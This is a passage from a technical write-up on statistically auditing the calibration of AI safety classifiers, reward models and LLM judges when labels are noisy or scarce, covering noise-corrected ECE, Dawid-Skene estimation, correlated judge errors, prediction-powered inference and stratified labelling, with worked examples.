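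The auditor can remove the bias by solving the equation for $m$:

$$m = \frac{y-a}{b-a} = \frac{0.52-0.10}{0.70} = 0.60.$$

This is the same as replacing each yes vote with $(1-0.1)/0.7 = 1.29$ and each no vote with $-0.1/0.7 = -0.14$, then averaging. The corrected labels have the right average, even though they are not probabilities.

The correction makes the estimate noisier because it divides by $b-a$, the rater's gap. With a gap of 0.7, the auditor needs about twice as many votes as true labels for the same precision in this bin. A rater who is wrong 35% of the time on both harmful and harmless prompts has a gap of 0.3, and the auditor would need about 11 times as many votes as true labels. At a gap of zero, the rater says yes equally often to harmful and harmless prompts, so the votes contain no information about harm.

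### Finding the error rates without the truth

One rater is not enough to estimate the error rates. The auditor observes one frequency, $y$, which depends on three unknowns, $a$, $b$ and $m$. Splitting the prompts by the guard's score doesn't solve this, because each group adds one observed frequency but also one new unknown, its share of harmful prompts.

Two raters without groups are not enough either. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* gives an example in which both raters say yes to 31% of items, both say no to 31%, and each says yes alone on 19%. If half of the items are truly positive, these votes fit equally well whether the first rater errs 10% of the time and the second 35%, or the reverse.

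The Hui-Walter method, which its authors developed for diagnostic tests, uses two raters and two groups with different shares of positive cases. An auditor can form the groups by splitting prompts at a score threshold. The guard doesn't have to be calibrated, as long as harm is more common in one group. For group $g$, let $\mu_g$ be the share of harmful prompts, $y_{1g}$ and $y_{2g}$ the raters' yes frequencies, and $y_{12g}$ the frequency with which both say yes. If the raters err independently once the truth is fixed, then

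$$y_{1g} = a_1 + (b_1-a_1)\mu_g, \qquad y_{2g} = a_2 + (b_2-a_2)\mu_g,$$

$$y_{12g} - y_{1g}y_{2g} = (b_1-a_1)(b_2-a_2)\,\mu_g(1-\mu_g).$$

The left side of the last equation is the covariance of the votes, which measures how much more often both raters vote yes than they would if their votes were unrelated. Two groups give six equations for six unknowns.

Suppose the auditor observes these votes:

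| Group | Rater 1 says yes | Rater 2 says yes | Both say yes | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 24% | 34% | 16% | 0.0784 |
| High scores | 52% | 62% | 44% | 0.1176 |

Both raters' yes frequencies rise by 28 points between the groups, so their gaps must be equal. The equations for rater 1 then reduce to

$$(y_{1g}-a_1)(b_1-y_{1g}) = \text{covariance}_g,$$

which gives $(0.24-a_1)(b_1-0.24) = 0.0784$ and $(0.52-a_1)(b_1-0.52) = 0.1176$. Subtracting one from the other gives $a_1+b_1 = 0.9$, and substituting back gives $a_1b_1 = 0.08$. Rater 1 therefore has a false-positive rate of 10% and a true-positive rate of 80%. The other equations give 20% and 90% for rater 2, and harm rates of 20% and 60% for the two groups.

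The estimates become unstable if the groups have similar harm rates, because the method divides by the difference between the groups' yes frequencies.

The Dawid-Skene model needs no groups if there are at least three informative raters. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent equations. The unknowns are the overall share of harmful prompts, $\mu$, and two error rates for each rater, also seven in total. The useful equations are

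$$C_{jk} = \mu(1-\mu)\,d_jd_k, \qquad T = \mu(1-\mu)(1-2\mu)\,d_1d_2d_3,$$

where $d_j$ is the gap of rater $j$, $C_{jk}$ is the covariance between two raters' votes, and $T$ is the average product of the three votes' deviations from their own means. If the auditor squares $T$ and divides it by the product of the three covariances, the gaps cancel. The resulting ratio $R$ depends only on the share of harmful prompts:

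$$R = \frac{(1-2\mu)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

If three raters each say yes 52% of the time, each pair has a covariance of 0.1176, and $T = -0.0165$, then the ratio is $1/6$ and $\mu$ is 0.4 or 0.6. The votes alone don't determine which, because swapping the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless" leaves the data unchanged. If the auditor assumes that rater 1 flags harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, $\mu$ must be 0.6 because $T$ is negative. Each gap is then $\sqrt{0.1176/0.24} = 0.7$, and each false-positive rate is $0.52 - 0.6\times0.7 = 0.10$.

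Auditors usually fit the model with expectation-maximisation. This algorithm uses the current estimates of the raters' error rates to estimate the probability that each item is positive, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats. It can settle on a solution that is not the best fit, so auditors run it from several starting points.

The problem is simpler for reward models because the auditor can randomise the order of each pair, so that the better response comes first half the time. If the raters have no position bias, then $d_1 = 2\sqrt{C_{12}C_{13}/C_{23}}$.

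### Noise-corrected ECE and its three sources of error

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* estimates ECE in the usual way, but with corrected labels in place of true ones. When several raters label each item, the auditor first combines their corrected labels. If the raters err independently, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each rater's corrected labels around the truth. For example, if 60% of prompts are harmful, the rater with error rates of 10% and 20% gets about 90% of the weight, and a rater whose error rates are both 35% gets the rest.

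The paper proves a bound on the difference between this estimate and the true ECE. For one rater, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the difference is at most

$$\underbrace{Lh}_{\text{binning}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\hat d}\sqrt{\frac{2(M\log 2+\log(2/\eta))}{n}}}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{\max(|\hat a-a|,\,|\hat b-b|)}{\hat d}}_{\text{rater error rates}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $h$ the width of the widest bin, $L$ a limit on how fast the calibration gap changes with the prediction, $n$ the number of items, and $\hat d = \hat b-\hat a$ the rater's estimated gap.

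Narrower bins reduce the binning error but increase the sampling error. With 10,000 items, ten bins, a gap of 0.7 and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 6.6 percentage points. This is a cautious worst case, and the errors in the paper's simulations were much smaller. The auditor can't turn the whole bound into a confidence interval, because the last term contains the raters' real error rates, which the auditor doesn't know.

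Errors in the estimated rates matter most where harm is rare. Suppose an auditor puts the first rater's false-positive rate at 13% when it is really 10%. In the 60% bin, the corrected frequency is still 58%. In a bin where 5% of prompts are harmful, the rater flags 13.5%, and the corrected frequency is $(0.135-0.13)/0.67 = 0.7\%$. A calibrated guard would appear to exaggerate the risk there sevenfold, however many prompts the auditor used.

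### What the experiments found

The paper first simulated three raters with false-positive rates of 8% to 18% and false-negative rates of 6% to 16%. With 8,000 items, the corrected estimate was off by about 0.4 percentage points on average for two miscalibrated models whose true ECEs were 9.0% and 8.3%. It was off by 1.3 points for a calibrated model, because taking absolute values turns sampling noise into apparent calibration error. Using all the data to estimate both the error rates and ECE worked better than using half for each. Majority voting did about as well as the correction for one of the miscalibrated models, so the correction isn't always worth its extra noise when raters are accurate and independent.

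The correction mattered more when the paper used noisy votes to recalibrate models. It took four tabular datasets, including ACSIncome, which involves predicting income from US survey data, and generated votes from two to four raters by flipping the original labels at random. Fixed-bin recalibration then replaced each model's predictions in a bin with the average label there. The paper measured ECE against the original labels:

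| Dataset | Before recalibration | Recalibrated to raw votes | Recalibrated to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

Raw votes made calibration worse on three of the four datasets. But corrected labels didn't help every recalibration method. On MEPS, temperature scaling raised ECE to 12.1% with corrected labels and to 19.1% with raw votes.

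These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the simulated raters erred independently and at fixed rates. A harder test used CIFAR-10N, in which three people labelled each image. The paper reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle" and audited the predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It estimated the raters' error rates from their votes alone and kept the dataset's original labels for checking:

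| Predictions | ECE against raw votes | Noise-corrected ECE | ECE against original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Recalibrated to raw votes | 0.5% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Recalibrated to corrected labels | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor using the raw votes would have chosen the worst of the three sets of predictions. The corrected ECE ranked them in the right order, even though real people's errors may not satisfy the assumptions. This is encouraging, but raters may share fewer misunderstandings about whether an image shows an animal than about whether a prompt breaks a safety policy, because the first question is much clearer.

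### Surrogate and proxy scoring rules

The same correction works for proper scoring rules. Let $\ell(1,q)$ and $\ell(0,q)$ be the losses of a prediction $q$ when the event does and doesn't occur, and let $u$ be the corrected label. The corrected loss is

$$\ell(0,q) + u\,[\ell(1,q)-\ell(0,q)].$$

For a harmful prompt, the first rater's corrected labels average $0.8\times1.29 - 0.2\times0.14 = 1$, and for a harmless prompt they average 0. The corrected loss therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary loss computed with the true labels. This holds for any scoring rule, because any loss on a binary label can be written as a linear function of that label.

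In the 60% bin, the miscalibrated prediction of 0.52 gets a better (lower) Brier score against raw votes than the prediction of 0.60, 0.250 compared with 0.256. The corrected Brier score for a prediction of 0.60 is 0.103 on a yes vote and 0.389 on a no vote. Since 52% of the votes are yes, the average is 0.240, which equals the expected score against true labels. The prediction of 0.52 has a corrected average of 0.246, which is worse.

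Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, call scores of this kind surrogate scoring rules and use them to reward honest forecasts when nobody can check the outcome. They show that a rater's vote is unrelated to the truth exactly when the false-positive and false-negative rates sum to 1, so the gap is zero. When the error rates are unknown, they give each task to three people. For each person, they estimate the average error rates of the others, then score that person against a randomly chosen peer. The method also needs one bit of outside information about how common each true answer is. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores were close to the participants' true average Brier scores.

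A surrogate score takes no absolute values, so unlike noise-corrected ECE, it has no upward bias in small samples when the error rates are known. But like any proper score, it doesn't isolate calibration error. Corrected log loss can also be negative for individual items. If the first rater says yes to a prompt that the model scores at 0.99, the corrected loss is −1.30, and it falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1. A recalibration method that minimises corrected log loss therefore has to keep its predictions away from 0 and 1.

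A proxy scoring rule replaces the unknown outcome with an estimate of its probability, such as a panel's average forecast. If the proxy $z$ equals the true probability $p$ on average, then

$$E[(q-z)^2] = (q-p)^2 + \text{Var}(z),$$

so the best prediction is still $q=p$. As with vote shares, the score can rank models but isn't comparable with an ordinary Brier score. The auditor doesn't need to know any rater's error rates, but must instead trust that the proxy is unbiased. The first rater's raw yes frequency is not, and in the 60% bin it would reward a prediction of 0.52.

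### When errors depend on the model's score

All these corrections assume that, among items with the same true label, a rater's error rates don't vary with the model's score. This assumption can easily fail in safety work, because a harmful request in subtle language is hard for both the rater and the safety classifier to recognize.

Suppose a calibrated guard gives 40% of prompts a 0.9 probability of harm and the rest 0.2. A rater catches 90% of the harmful prompts with high scores but only 50% of those with low scores, for an overall true-positive rate of 80%. The false-positive rate is 10% in both bins. If the auditor uses the overall rates to correct each bin, the estimated frequency of harm is 1.03 in the high bin and 0.11 in the low one. The guard then appears to have an ECE of about 10%, although its real ECE is zero.

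A frequency can't exceed 1, so an estimate of 1.03 in a large sample shows that the assumed error rates are wrong. The estimate for the low bin is a possible frequency, so the auditor can't detect the problem there in the same way. With enough raters, an auditor could estimate separate error rates for each range of scores, but each range would then need enough votes of its own.

### When raters share mistakes

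Correcting for known error rates doesn't require raters to err independently, but estimating those rates from votes alone does. Suppose 60% of prompts are harmful, and one in six harmful prompts uses coded language that no LLM judge recognises. Each judge flags 80% of the other harmful prompts, and 10% of both the coded and the harmless prompts. The votes would look the same if only 50% of prompts were harmful, so Dawid-Skene would estimate 50%. A guard that correctly predicts 60% on average would then appear to be 10 points too high. Adding more judges that miss the same prompts wouldn't help, and no test of the model's fit can detect the problem. But if the auditor knew from trusted labels that each judge catches only 68.3% of all harmful prompts, correcting the 45% flag rate would give the right answer, $(0.45-0.10)/(0.683-0.10) = 0.60$.

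Researchers have found strong error correlations among LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, taking the majority of its 100 human votes as the truth. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of those. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent votes:

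$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

However many judges the auditor added at this correlation, the effective number could not exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

Ambiguous items where the human majority is wrong could explain part of this correlation, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, whose pairs have a designated better response. Using different prompts made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

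Kohli also tested Dawid-Skene as a way to combine the nine votes. Its accuracy was 70.7% on one ChaosNLI dataset, against 72.0% for a simple majority, and 89.5% on another, against 88.7%. It made no difference on RewardBench. These tests measure the accuracy of the chosen labels, not of calibration estimates, but Dawid-Skene chooses labels using its estimated error rates, so the lack of a consistent gain is a reason to doubt those estimates.

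More capable judges don't necessarily err more independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Their accuracies ranged from 91% to 93%, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

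These last figures would badly mislead an auditor who estimated error rates from votes alone. Suppose three judges have them, the auditor randomises the order of the responses, and each judge errs equally often whichever response is better. The judges' real gap is $0.71-0.29 = 0.42$, and the covariance between two judges' votes is

$$\underbrace{0.25\times0.42^2}_{\text{from the truth}} + \underbrace{0.60\times0.29\times0.71}_{\text{from shared errors}} \approx 0.168.$$

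Dawid-Skene assumes that all of the covariance comes from the true label. It therefore gives a gap of $2\sqrt{0.168} = 0.82$ and an error rate of 9% for judges whose actual error rate is 29%. In a bin where the first response is better in 80% of pairs, the judges choose it in 62.6%, and the correction raises this only to 65%. A reward model that correctly gives these pairs a probability of 0.8 would still look overconfident by 15 points.

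Mistakes in the reference labels may have inflated the measured correlations, because judges who are right about a mislabelled pair are all marked wrong. If 5% of labels were wrong, independent judges with 95% accuracy would appear to have an error correlation of 0.45. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels and found little change, but they did this for weaker open-weight judges, which make so many errors of their own that label errors matter less. Label errors are unlikely to explain all of the measured correlation, though, because they should also create a noticeable correlation between the frontier judges and the weaker ones, and that correlation was only 0.07.

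Correlated judges also make an audit look more precise than it is. Hossain and colleagues tested whether judges favoured the reference response in sets of 100 pairs, with ten votes per pair. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. An auditor should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts or pairs, with all their votes, rather than individual votes.

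Choosing judges from different developers may not make their errors less correlated. In the same study, frontier judges from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the combined majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. An auditor estimating error rates may therefore prefer a different group of judges from one who only wants the most accurate labels.

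## How far does a small set of trusted labels go?

With a few hundred trusted labels, an auditor can measure how often an LLM judge errs instead of assuming that several judges err independently. The auditor can also use the labels to check the audited model directly. Sampling error is the main difficulty in both uses, because it inflates ECE estimates and lets badly calibrated models pass calibration tests.

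### Why small samples inflate ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard gives 20 prompts a 0.9 probability of harm. On average 18 of them are harmful, but the number varies from sample to sample, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. The expected gap is therefore about 0.05, although the true gap is zero. For $n$ labels and a probability $p$, it is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

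If the auditor spreads 200 labels evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated guard has an average measured ECE of about 7%. With 2,000 labels, the average is about 2%.

Squared gaps are easier to correct. If all predictions in a bin equal $p$ and a share $\bar y$ of its $n$ labels are positive, an unbiased estimate of the squared gap is

$$(\bar y-p)^2-\frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n-1},$$

which is the correction of Mimori and colleagues applied to the prompts in a bin rather than the votes on one item. If 17 of the 20 prompts are harmful, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0067, so the estimate is −0.0042. The auditor should keep such negative values when averaging over bins, because they offset the positive values that a calibrated model also produces by chance.

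ECE has no exact correction of this kind. The auditor can instead draw artificial labels from the model's own probabilities, compute ECE on them, and repeat this many times. The average is the ECE that a calibrated model would show with the same predictions and sample size. Subtracting it from the measured ECE works roughly for a well-calibrated model but overcorrects for a poorly calibrated one. If the true gap in a bin is 0.3, sampling noise almost never changes the sign of the measured gap, so taking the absolute value adds hardly any bias.

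### Intervals and calibration tests

For the bin with 17 harmful prompts out of 20, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 64% to 95%. The data are compatible with perfect calibration at 0.9 and with a guard that overstates the risk by 25 points.

The bootstrap, which resamples the labelled items to see how much an estimate varies, is a poor choice here. If all 20 prompts are harmful, every resample contains only harmful prompts, and the interval collapses to the single point 100%. The Wilson interval still extends down to 84%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, based on simulations, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels.

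The auditor can also use the artificial labels to test calibration. The test counts how often they give an ECE at least as large as the measured one, and rejects calibration if this happens less than 5% of the time. In the bin of 20, it rejects only if 15 or fewer prompts are harmful. If the true frequency of harmful prompts is 0.8, the guard is off by 10 points but still passes 63% of the time. With 200 labels, it would pass only about 2% of the time.

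Failing to reject calibration may only mean that the sample was small. To establish calibration, the auditor has to set a tolerance in advance, such as five percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within it. Even a perfectly calibrated bin at 0.9 needs about 300 labels to have an 80% chance of passing this test with a 90% interval.

### Rare errors and rare positives

Wang derives how many labels an auditor needs when a model is seldom wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong verdicts, $m$ the number of labels and $L$ the limit on how fast the calibration gap changes with confidence. With $B$ bins, averaging within a bin hides an error of up to $L/B$, while label noise adds about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. At the best compromise between the two, the error of the ECE estimate is of the order

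$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}, \quad\text{so a precision of } \delta \text{ needs about } m=\frac{L\varepsilon}{\delta^3} \text{ labels.}$$

For a model that gets 15% of questions wrong, with $L=1$, this gives an error of 8.4 points on a 250-question MMLU subject and 2.2 points on the full set of 14,042 questions.

An auditor of a model with a 1% error rate would want a precision of about one percentage point. Setting $\delta=\varepsilon$ gives $L/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000 labels. Detecting that a gap of that size exists takes only about $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 labels. Fewer would not be enough, since even 100 random labels have a 37% chance of containing no errors. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing audits than for deciding exactly how many labels to collect.

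The formula contains a cube because it allows any smooth pattern of gaps, which requires the auditor to use ever narrower bins. If the auditor instead estimates the ECE of ten fixed bins, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, but the estimate misses gaps that cancel within a bin.

Wang also claims that an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to label needs only about $\varepsilon/\delta^2$ labels. The published proof is incomplete because it assumes that a smooth calibration gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range of scores, but a gap can also be smooth and near zero at every score. In a test on MMLU, ECE estimates from 2,000 chosen labels were off by only 0.8 to 0.9 points for three models. But those models were overconfident at almost every score, so their ECE was nearly equal to average confidence minus accuracy. A random sample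 of 2,000 labels would estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.8 to 1.0 points.

The error rate $\varepsilon$ is related to the share of harmful prompts but distinct from it. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a guard that calls everything safe has an error rate of 1%. Most useful guards make fewer mistakes than that, so the requirement of 10,000 or more labels applies to them on such traffic.

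A small set of trusted labels can miss large relative errors at the low end of the probability scale. Suppose a safety classifier gives most prompts a 0.01 probability of harm. An auditor needs about 1,000 labels from those prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true frequency is 2%. Even if none of 300 labeled prompts were harmful, the true frequency could still be 1%.

### Prediction-powered inference

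An LLM judge can label every item cheaply but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the trusted labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on all the items.

Suppose a guard's average score in one bin is 0.90. The judge says yes to 84% of all the items in the bin. On 200 randomly chosen items with trusted labels, the judge says yes to 85% and humans say yes to 78%, so the judge's yes rate is 7 points too high. The corrected frequency is

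$$0.84-(0.85-0.78)=0.77,$$

and the guard overstates the risk by 13 points. The uncorrected judge would have put the gap at 6 points.

The correction is unbiased regardless of why the judge makes mistakes, even if it shares the guard's blind spots or does worse than chance. But the 200 items must be a random sample of the bin, and the human labels must be right. The auditor also needs a separate correction for each bin. If the judge's flag rate is 7 points too high in the high-score bin and 7 points too low in the low-score bin, its average error over both bins is zero, and a single correction would change nothing.

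The precision depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree, not just on the 7-point difference. Suppose that the judge wrongly says yes to 20 of the 200 items and wrongly says no to 6. The variance of the corrected frequency is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{0.84\times0.16}{10{,}000}}_{\text{judge labels}}+\underbrace{\frac{0.13-0.07^2}{200}}_{\text{correction}}$$

if the bin contains 10,000 further items with judge labels only. The standard error is 2.5 points, almost all of it from the correction, compared with 2.9 points for the human labels alone. More judge labels would barely help.

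A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human frequency and moves it only part of the way:

$$0.78+\lambda\,(0.84-0.85).$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda=0$ it uses only the human labels. The auditor chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, which here gives $\lambda=0.67$. When judge labels are plentiful, the best $\lambda$ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. That fraction is 0.35 in this bin, so 65 human labels with the judge are about as informative as 100 without it.

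### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The trusted labels also give the judge's error rates, which the auditor can use in the correction formula for unreliable raters. In this bin the judge says yes to 150 of the 156 harmful items (a sensitivity of 96%) and to 20 of the 44 harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 45%). The corrected frequency is

$$\frac{0.84-0.455}{0.962-0.455}=0.76.$$

The two corrections nearly agree, but their precision differs:

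| Estimate | Frequency of harm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 84% | 0.4 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 78% | 2.9 points |
| PPI | 77% | 2.5 points |
| PPI++ | 77% | 2.4 points |
| Correction by error rates | 76% | 4.3 points |

Correcting by error rates does worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the human labels only to estimate the error rates, discarding their direct evidence of how often harm occurs, and then divides by a gap of only 0.51. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than this correction in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the lowest variance possible.

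If the judge catches 96% of harmful prompts wherever they come from, an auditor can reuse that figure when the share of harmful prompts changes, whereas PPI needs new trusted labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested such reuse on answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions. On biology questions, the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates of the judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another's can therefore make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. An auditor who compares two guards should measure the judge's error rates separately for each.

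Very small samples may justify a compromise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the frequency and both error rates together, but restrict each error rate to a 75% interval calculated from the trusted labels. In the bin above, the false-positive rate would have to lie between about 37% and 54%. The restriction adds some bias but removes more variance. It lowered the mean squared error of estimated failure rates by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues applied it separately at each level of judge confidence.

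### When a judge saves human labels

A judge or reward model can be useless or even harmful if its scores are in the wrong units. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) estimated how often people prefer one language model's responses to another's, using 100 human labels and public evaluators' scores on the remaining comparisons. The labels alone gave a mean squared error of 0.0014, a typical error of about 4 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with the raw scores gave 0.495, a typical error of 70 points. PPI is still unbiased, but its correction varies widely when an evaluator's scores range over many units.

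Rescaling the scores removed this problem. Van der Laan and van der Laan fitted a straight line from score to human label on the 100 labelled comparisons, then averaged the fitted values over all the comparisons. This method is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Its error was 2.4% lower than that of the labels alone, and 9.8% lower on a second benchmark, which consists of correct and incorrect answers. The small gain on human preferences suggests that even rescaled scores are weak predictors of how a person will vote on a given pair.

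A hundred labels can be much more useful for correcting a model's probabilities than for measuring a frequency. On mathematical problems, the reward model ArmoRM's raw scores, treated as probabilities that an answer is correct, had a mean squared error of 0.468, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Van der Laan and van der Laan used 100 labels to fit Platt scaling, which is temperature scaling with an added constant, and reduced the error on the remaining answers to 0.202.

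Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for the bin in the example is between these two thresholds.

A judge's raw accuracy is a poor guide to whether using it will save human labels. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026), eight models judged one another's answers. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro. But GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been 80.5% accurate. Using Claude Sonnet 5 with the error-rate correction would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers at random.

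Only 6 of the 56 judge-model pairs reduced the number of human labels needed on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These results understate how useful judges are in general, because they apply only to the error-rate correction. In large samples, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is never less precise than the human labels alone.

### Keeping weak judges

An auditor with several judges might keep only the most accurate. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that weak judges are worth keeping when trusted labels are available to learn how much weight each deserves. If a judge agrees with $c$ of $n$ trusted labels, its vote adds or subtracts

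$$\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$$

to the log-odds that the first response is better. A judge who is right on 140 of 200 pairs gets a weight of 0.84. One who is right on only 60 gets −0.84, so its votes count in reverse and are just as informative. A judge at exactly 50% gets zero. Li then recalibrates the combined probability on the same trusted labels, which can correct the overconfidence that comes from adding up correlated votes.

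| Benchmark | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The principle is sound in large samples, because an extra judge can't raise the lowest achievable loss under a proper scoring rule. But these losses seem implausibly low. A probability on the wrong side of 0.5 has a log loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.006 on RewardBench means that the panel chose the wrong response in fewer than 1% of pairs. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the majority of three frontier judges was wrong on almost 7% of a sample from that benchmark. A dataset that always listed the better response first would produce such low losses, since recalibration could learn to favour the first response regardless of the judges' outputs.

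The experiments also used half of each benchmark as trusted labels, which is over 900 pairs for RewardBench 2. With 20 labels, the auditor could not distinguish a good judge from one that did well by chance, let alone set 174 weights.

### Which items to label

The auditor can learn more from a fixed number of labels by sampling separately within bands of the model's score and then weighting each band by its share of the traffic. In the earlier example, a guard scores 200 of 10,000 prompts at 0.9. Only 80 of those 200 are harmful, along with 20 of the other 9,800. A random sample of 200 prompts would contain about four with high scores, too few to reveal the overconfidence. Labelling 100 prompts from each band would reveal it, because only about 40 of the 100 high-scoring prompts would be harmful.

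The auditor must not pool these labels. About 20% of the labelled prompts are harmful, but only 1% of the traffic is. If the auditor finds 40 harmful prompts in the high band and none in the low one, the weighted estimate is

$$0.02\times0.40+0.98\times0=0.8\%.$$

The audit is now weakest in the low band, where a sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful prompts. Finding none is compatible with up to 3% of the band being harmful, or almost 300 missed prompts. Estimating how much harm the guard misses would take most of the labeling budget, much more than checking its high scores.

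Choi and colleagues tested this kind of sampling for a different quantity, a model's overall accuracy. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions into bands by the confidence it stated and drew 200 labels. Drawing the same number from each band gave a typical error of 4.6 points. Drawing in proportion to each band's size gave 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. Equal numbers did badly because most answers had similar confidence, so many labels went to bands that contained few answers. An auditor interested in calibration at high scores may still prefer equal numbers, because proportional sampling leaves small bands almost unlabelled.

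The method only needs the stated confidence to separate answers with different error rates. The confidence does not have to be calibrated, because the weighting corrects for miscalibration. This matters on MMMU-Pro, where all eight models were overconfident on average, by 10 to 60 points.

Without random sampling within each band, labelling 200 of the 8,000 answers proves only that accuracy is between 2% and 99.5%, because the unlabelled answers could all be wrong or all be right.

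### Errors that remain after calibration

Trusted labels can also reveal a lack of discrimination, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE does not measure this. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that states 0.8 confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but always fails on questions that require converting minutes to hours.

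The auditor can find such groups of questions by subtracting the model's probability from each trusted label and looking for patterns in the differences. In the example, the differences average −0.8 on conversion questions and +0.2 on the rest. If the auditor has listed suspect features in advance, such as fiction or a particular language, comparing group averages is enough. Dey and colleagues use a more general test, which multiplies the differences for each pair of prompts and gives more weight to pairs with similar features. The weighted average is positive if similar prompts tend to have errors in the same direction. The test leaves out pairs of answers to the same prompt because they may share a mistake by chance, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

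Dey and colleagues also use a betting rule, like the one in Kato's certificates, to decide when to adopt a correction to a model's confidence. Agreement with a second model can't decide this, because by that measure its own probabilities would always score best. In the betting rule, an imaginary capital starts at 1, grows after each labelled prompt on which the correction has a lower squared error than the original, and shrinks after each one on which it has a higher error. When only one correction is proposed, the auditor adopts it only if the capital reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the correction is no better than the original.

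The betting rule needs many labels when the improvement is small. Correcting 0.9 to 0.8 in the example lowers the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, and the capital would typically reach 20 after about 500 labelled prompts. The rule is still less cautious than a standard alternative based on confidence bounds. In 47,400 simulated audits, it adopted a correction that lowered the error on held-out data 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the alternative. A lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to send for review, so an auditor of an escalation policy should test those decisions directly.

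## Can labels from other data stand in for the missing ones?

An auditor with no labels for current traffic may still have thousands for an old benchmark, or a record of violations that moderators have confirmed. These labels can replace the missing ones if the auditor knows how the labeled data relates to current traffic. If the auditor gets this relation wrong, correcting a model's probabilities can make them worse.

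### When harmful prompts become rare

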